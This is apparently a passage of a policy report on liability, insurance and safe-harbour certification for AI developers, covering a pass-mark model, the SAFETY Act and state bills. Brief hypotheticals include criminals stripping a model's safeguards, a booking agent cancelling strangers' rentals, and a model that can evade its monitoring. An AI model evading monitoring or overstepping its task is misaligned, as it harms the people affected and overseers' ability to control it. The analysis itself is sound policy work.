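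An AI disaster might have no obvious location or owner. Suppose criminals download a model, remove its safeguards and use it with two other companies' models to attack a port. Under exclusive liability, the port wouldn't have to sue everyone involved, but a court would still have to decide which developer was liable. If the criminals left no trace of the models they used, no developer would pay, and even the best-designed insurance mandate wouldn't cover the damage. Even nuclear insurers have difficulty with harms that emerge slowly. Some people have recently claimed for illnesses they attribute to radiation in the 1960s, and these claims are much harder to settle than those of an evacuated family.

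Schemes that pay out after a loss cannot address the risk of human extinction. An insurer has no reason to charge for the risk, because it would never receive a claim. Bond investors would not ask for extra interest either, since repayment would be worthless. Trout notes that the same is true of governments, which could not pay or collect anything after such an event.

A fee collected in advance avoids this weakness, which is the best argument for his survey scheme. But the fee would rest entirely on numbers that nobody could check. If the government valued the loss at $1,000 trillion and the experts put the chance at one in a million per training run, the developer would owe $1 billion. An estimate of one in 100,000 would raise the fee to $10 billion, which might stop the run. A small shift in expert opinion could therefore decide whether anyone built the model.

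## Legal protection in return for evidence of safety

A government can reward safety before any accident by reducing the liability of companies that produce evidence of it. Lawyers call such a rule a safe harbour. An insurer with no claims to study may give no discount for a precaution, but under a safe harbour, a company that takes the precaution can gain legal protection as soon as it passes a test. It gains no extra protection, though, for making its product safer in ways the test misses.

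### Why companies aim for the pass mark

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models the certification of AI agents. The certificate stops an online platform from rejecting an agent merely because it is automated, but the same economics apply to a certificate that reduces liability.

A company that invests i in safety has a risk of K(i), which falls as i rises. The permitted risk is K̄. If the certifier could measure risk perfectly, the company would invest just enough to bring K(i) down to K̄ and then stop. In practice the measurement contains a random error, so the company passes with probability

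F(K̄ − K(i))

where F(x) is the chance that the error is no larger than x. One more dollar of investment raises the chance of passing by

f(K̄ − K(i)) × (−K′(i))

where f measures how common errors of a given size are. Small errors are usually more common than large ones, so a dollar does most to raise the chance of passing when the company's risk is close to the permitted level.

The uninsured company with $2 billion in assets could cause a $10 billion accident. Suppose the government permits a yearly risk of 1.25 per cent, and a company that a certifier finds within that limit owes nothing if the accident happens. The certifier's errors in estimating the risk follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

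| Fall in the yearly risk | Chance of passing, before and after | Yearly saving under ordinary liability | Yearly saving with the safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% to 2% | Almost nil, almost nil | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2% to 1.5% | Almost nil, 11% | $10 million | $13.2 million |
| 1.5% to 1% | 11%, 89% | $10 million | $24.7 million |
| 1% to 0.5% | 89%, almost certain | $10 million | $2.1 million |

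Each fall in risk of half a percentage point prevents $50 million of expected harm. If each costs $20 million, the company would pay for none of them under ordinary liability. The safe harbour makes only the fall from 1.5 to 1 per cent worthwhile. A company that starts at 2 per cent still does nothing, because reaching 1 per cent would cost it $40 million and save it $37.9 million.

The last row shows that the safe harbour can make a company less careful if it is rich enough to pay for the whole accident. Under ordinary liability, such a company would spend the $20 million to go from 1 to 0.5 per cent, because doing so would save it $50 million. With the safe harbour it would save only $10.6 million, so it stops at 1 per cent.

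Better measurement increases the reward near the pass mark. If the measurement's standard deviation were a full percentage point, going from 1.5 to 1 per cent would save the $2 billion company $9.9 million, slightly less than it would save with no safe harbour.

Errors also cause some companies to pass or fail wrongly. In the example, a company with a 1.5 per cent risk has an 11 per cent chance of a false pass, and one with a 1 per cent risk has an 11 per cent chance of a false failure. A certifier can reduce false passes by being stricter. If it protected only companies with at least a 95 per cent chance of measuring below the limit, the effective limit would fall from 1.25 to about 0.92 per cent, and the company with a 1 per cent risk would not qualify. Zhang and Xu recommend monitoring, continued liability and suspension to deal with false passes, and appeals and retests to deal with false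 failures.

Choosing the pass mark is also difficult, because a lenient one changes little and companies don't apply if it is very strict. In Zhang and Xu's simulation, certification beat both alternatives they considered only when the permitted risk fell in a band covering about 17 per cent of the range they tried. They chose the simulation's numbers for illustration, so the width of that band is not evidence about real AI systems.

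### The SAFETY Act

After the attacks of September 2001, companies that made security equipment feared that lawsuits over a single missed bomb could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002, or SAFETY Act. According to The Nevada Independent, the act offers companies liability protection in return for developing or providing security products and services.

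Suppose a company that makes a scanner for stadium entrances applies to the Department of Homeland Security for legal protection. It submits a description of the scanner, test results, its record with existing customers and details of its insurance. The department considers whether the scanner works, whether it is ready to use, and how exposed the public would be without it. The department also considers whether the company's potential liability is extraordinarily large or hard to quantify, and whether the company would probably keep the scanner off the market without legal protection.

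The department cannot wait for attacks to find out whether the scanner works, so the Act requires it to evaluate every scientific study that is feasible. Testers might hide 200 dummy bombs among ordinary bags. If the scanner finds 190, its detection rate is about 95 per cent. This is good evidence of how well the scanner detects bombs, but not of how many attacks it would prevent, since attackers can go elsewhere.

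A maker that succeeds receives a designation, which limits its liability for a terrorist attack to the amount of insurance the department requires. Victims can sue only in federal court and cannot claim punitive damages. The department's rules also allow claims about the product only against its maker, which protects customers. After a further review of the product's design and safety, the maker can also receive a certification. Courts then presume that the maker has a complete defence, and victims can defeat the presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the information it gave the department.

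The required insurance cannot exceed what the world's insurers offer at prices that would not unreasonably distort the price of the product. If the required coverage is $100 million and an attack causes $2 billion of harm, the scanner's maker owes at most $100 million. The Act provides no shared fund like the one for nuclear accidents to pay the rest.

Courts have said very little about this protection. In October 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel killed 60 people at a music festival. MGM, which owned the hotel and the festival site, had hired a security firm with a SAFETY Act designation. In July 2018 MGM sued the victims, asking federal courts to declare that the firm's designation freed MGM from liability too (Pashkoff, 2018, *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*). A lawyer quoted by Venable (2018) believed this was the first time anyone had tested the Act, which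 was then nearly 16 years old.

Another lawyer, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *MGM’s lawsuit against Las Vegas shooting victims, explained*, disagreed with MGM. The lawyer thought that the protection applies only after the homeland security secretary has declared an event an act of terrorism, and that the firm's designation did not remove all of MGM's own liability. No court decided either point, because MGM agreed in 2019 to pay up to $800 million to settle the victims' claims.

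Several football and baseball stadiums had obtained designations under the Act, and MGM's security firm advertised its own prominently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018). This is evidence that companies will submit to an official review to get legal protection, but qualifying attacks are too rare to show whether the protection makes them safer.

CSIS presents the Act as a precedent for AI, and it fits a company selling a tool that monitors AI agents much better than it fits the developer of the agents. A scanner maker reduces a danger that terrorists create, so giving it legal protection can bring more defences into use, but an AI developer creates much of the danger itself.

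### What California adopted

California considered a far stronger protection for AI than it eventually passed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the original bill, under which private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified AI systems. Certification would have been a defence to any claim for injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional.

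That defence would have covered businesses using the system as well as its developer. If the removal firm's booking agent had held a certificate, the family with the ruined furniture could not have recovered anything from the vendor or the firm, even if the firm had already seen the agent cancel strangers' rentals. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified driving software but puts the vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian.

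The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption, which victims could rebut with evidence, that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. The later version described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) no longer included even this presumption. It contained safety standards but no immunity.

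Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, and does not require anyone to have one. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Newsom also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. CSIS's paper, published before the signing, describes SB 813 as a safe harbour.

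### Other laws and bills

Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot of a similar idea, with up to five approved verifiers, from October 2027 to March 2031. A near-identical section in Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) has slightly earlier dates. Each applicant proposes which harms it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it, and the state decides whether to accept the proposal.

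A verified developer can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but only for the harms that the verifier's programme covers. It cannot use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency.

Ohio's House Bill 628 goes much further. According to CSIS, verification would create a presumption that the company is not liable for harms in the verified category. Victims could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, misrepresented facts to the verifier, or concealed serious risks discovered later. The bill was still in committee in early August 2026.

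Some proposals would protect developers from liability if they publish information, without requiring an outside check. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, concerns AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. A developer would be immune from claims over the AI's errors if it published technical documentation and explained the product's known limits. The bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. In Illinois, Senate Bill 3444 would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters if they had published safety plans and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The law that Illinois adopted in July 2026 requires outside audits but, as CSIS notes, attaches no legal consequence to the results.

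| Law or bill | Evidence | Who checks it | Protection | When the company loses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act (in force) | Tests and studies of a security product | Homeland Security | Liability limited to the required insurance | Significant changes to the product |
| California SB 813 (in force from January 2027) | Voluntary audit | Private auditor | A court can take the audit into account | The court decides its weight |
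| Connecticut pilot (from October 2027) | Verification against approved risk levels | Up to five approved verifiers | Evidence in private lawsuits | Recklessness, misrepresentation or ignoring required corrections |
| Ohio HB 628 (proposed) | Verification | Verifier licensed by the attorney general | Presumption against liability | Strong proof of intent, misrepresentation or concealment |
| RISE Act (proposed) | Published documentation | Nobody in advance | Immunity for errors in professional use | Recklessness or outdated documentation |
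| Illinois SB 3444 (proposed) | Published safety plans | Nobody in advance | No liability for disasters | Intent or recklessness |

The bills that require the least evidence offer some of the strongest protection. A published plan states what a developer intends to do, but it is weak evidence that the developer follows the plan, and even weaker evidence that following it reduces the risk.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. The federal draft would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier within a year and undergo a review every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

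### What the protection buys

The best argument for a safe harbour is that it creates demand for testing. Suppose verification costs $5 million a year, and the $2 billion company has a 1 per cent annual risk of the accident and a 60 per cent chance of losing the resulting lawsuit, so it expects to lose $12 million a year. If verification counts only as evidence and lowers the chance of losing the lawsuit to 50 per cent, it saves the company $2 million, which is less than it costs, and the company doesn't buy it. If a strong presumption lowers the chance to 5 per cent, verification saves $11 million and the company buys it.

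But the strong presumption removes most of the reason to reduce risk any further. Halving the risk of an accident would save the company $5 million a year if it had a 50 per cent chance of losing in court, but only $500,000 if it had a 5 per cent chance. A legislature that wants every developer to volunteer for testing has to give up much of the deterrence that liability provides.

Governments can avoid this trade-off by requiring the tests, which leaves liability intact. Anthropic now favours this approach. The Assembly committee quotes Anthropic's proposal that the largest developers engage evaluators who have no financial interest in the developers, can use their most capable models and can publish criticism. However, a legislature has to pass the requirement, and requiring tests does not by itself make them good.

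Supporters also argue that a safe harbour makes the law more predictable, because a developer could learn what standard it had to meet before launch instead of from a jury years later. Academics and other experts who backed SB 813 added that independent specialists can update standards faster than a government agency.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, replied that courts already consider whether a company followed good industry standards. They argued that a company can therefore show it followed a verifier's standards as evidence of due care, but should not escape liability if those standards were poor. This is a strong argument against immunity, but it means the developer has to wait for a court to decide which standards were good. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the original bill would even be predictable, because terms such as "heightened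 care" had no objective definition.

### Ticking boxes and unlisted risks

The Senate committee feared that certified developers would do the minimum and stop looking for new dangers. The last row of the pass-mark example supports that fear. Regular retesting helps when a system changes, and Connecticut requires verifiers to reassess a model after a material change. But retesting gives a company that passes easily no reason to improve.

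A higher standard with a larger reward would give such a company something to aim for. The June 2026 version of SB 813 had a minimum standard and an advanced one, but the enacted law has neither.

Developers may also neglect dangers that nobody tests for. Connecticut and Ohio reduce this problem by limiting the protection to harms covered by the verification, so a developer verified against data leaks would remain fully liable if its agent wrecked a factory. The original California bill had no such limit. Even with this limit, a developer with a fixed safety budget may move staff from uncovered risks to covered ones, because work on covered risks earns a certificate as well as preventing claims.

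Connecticut must evaluate its pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot starts. If 20 models were verified on the first day and none caused a serious accident, the state would have 25 model-years of evidence. By the rule of three, the yearly risk per model could still be as high as 12 per cent. The evaluation can show whether developers took part and whether verifiers found faults, but not whether verification prevents disasters.

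### Verifiers paid by those they check

A verifier that depends on developers for income has a reason to pass them. Weil, like Zeltser writing about AIUC, compares such verifiers to credit rating agencies, and stresses that companies could shop among the agencies for a favourable rating.

A company can improve its chance of passing by shopping among verifiers, even if every verifier is honest. The company with a 1.5 per cent risk in the earlier example has an 11 per cent chance of passing one test. If it tried five verifiers whose errors were independent, and needed only one pass, its chance would rise to 43 per cent. Connecticut's requirement that companies take part in a way that is transparent to the public may expose such shopping, but only if it covers failed attempts.

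CSIS overstates the difference between AI verifiers and rating agencies when it replies that states will license the verifiers, whereas nobody supervised the agencies. American regulators began officially recognizing some rating agencies in 1975, and Congress strengthened their supervision in 2006. Connecticut's act also does not explicitly bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check, although CSIS says that both the Connecticut and Ohio texts do. The act requires applicants to describe their policies for avoiding conflicts of interest, and lets the state remove a verifier that is not independent.

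Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, funded the paper. It also sponsored SB 813 and, according to the Senate committee's analysis, hoped to become a certifier itself.

CSIS's better reply is that an insurer who relies on a verification risks its own money, and so has a reason to watch for lenient verifiers. This helps only where someone sells the insurance, since a court that gives weight to a verification loses no money if the verifier was wrong.

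California lets a verifier charge the company it assesses, but not on terms that depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing, but a verifier may still worry that a client who fails will hire a different verifier next year.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a stronger remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a common fund and subject to repeat checks. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Neither California nor Connecticut assigns verifiers this way. The remedy would be harder to apply to AI,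 because a second tester may not know the right answer either, but random assignment would at least stop developers from choosing lenient verifiers.

### Internal reports and executives' cover

A scheme that relies on evidence of safety also needs staff to write down what they find. David Sacks suggested, according to Hindustan Times, that an insurer could use such a record to deny cover to executives. That possibility gives companies a reason not to keep one.

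Suppose a researcher reports in March that a new model can evade its monitoring, and the chief executive reads the report. In June the company renews its directors and officers insurance, and its executives state on the application that they know of nothing that could lead to a claim. In November the model causes an accident, shareholders sue, and the insurer finds the March report. The insurer may refuse to pay because the application was false. If the researcher had kept quiet, the insurer would have had much less evidence to justify refusing.

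The Ohio bill could also discourage developers from looking for risks. A developer would lose its protection if it concealed a serious risk that it discovered after verification, but not if it failed to look for one.

Existing law and insurance somewhat discourage deliberate ignorance. Many policies let executives notify the insurer of a problem before anyone sues, which can secure cover for a later claim. The executives in the example could have kept their cover by passing on the report in March. Directors who avoid bad news also take a legal risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of an ice cream company after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board had allegedly made no effort to monitor food safety.

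A safe harbour could go further by requiring developers to run tests on a fixed schedule and send every result to the verifier. Executives would then gain little by keeping their staff quiet, because the verifier would already have any bad results.
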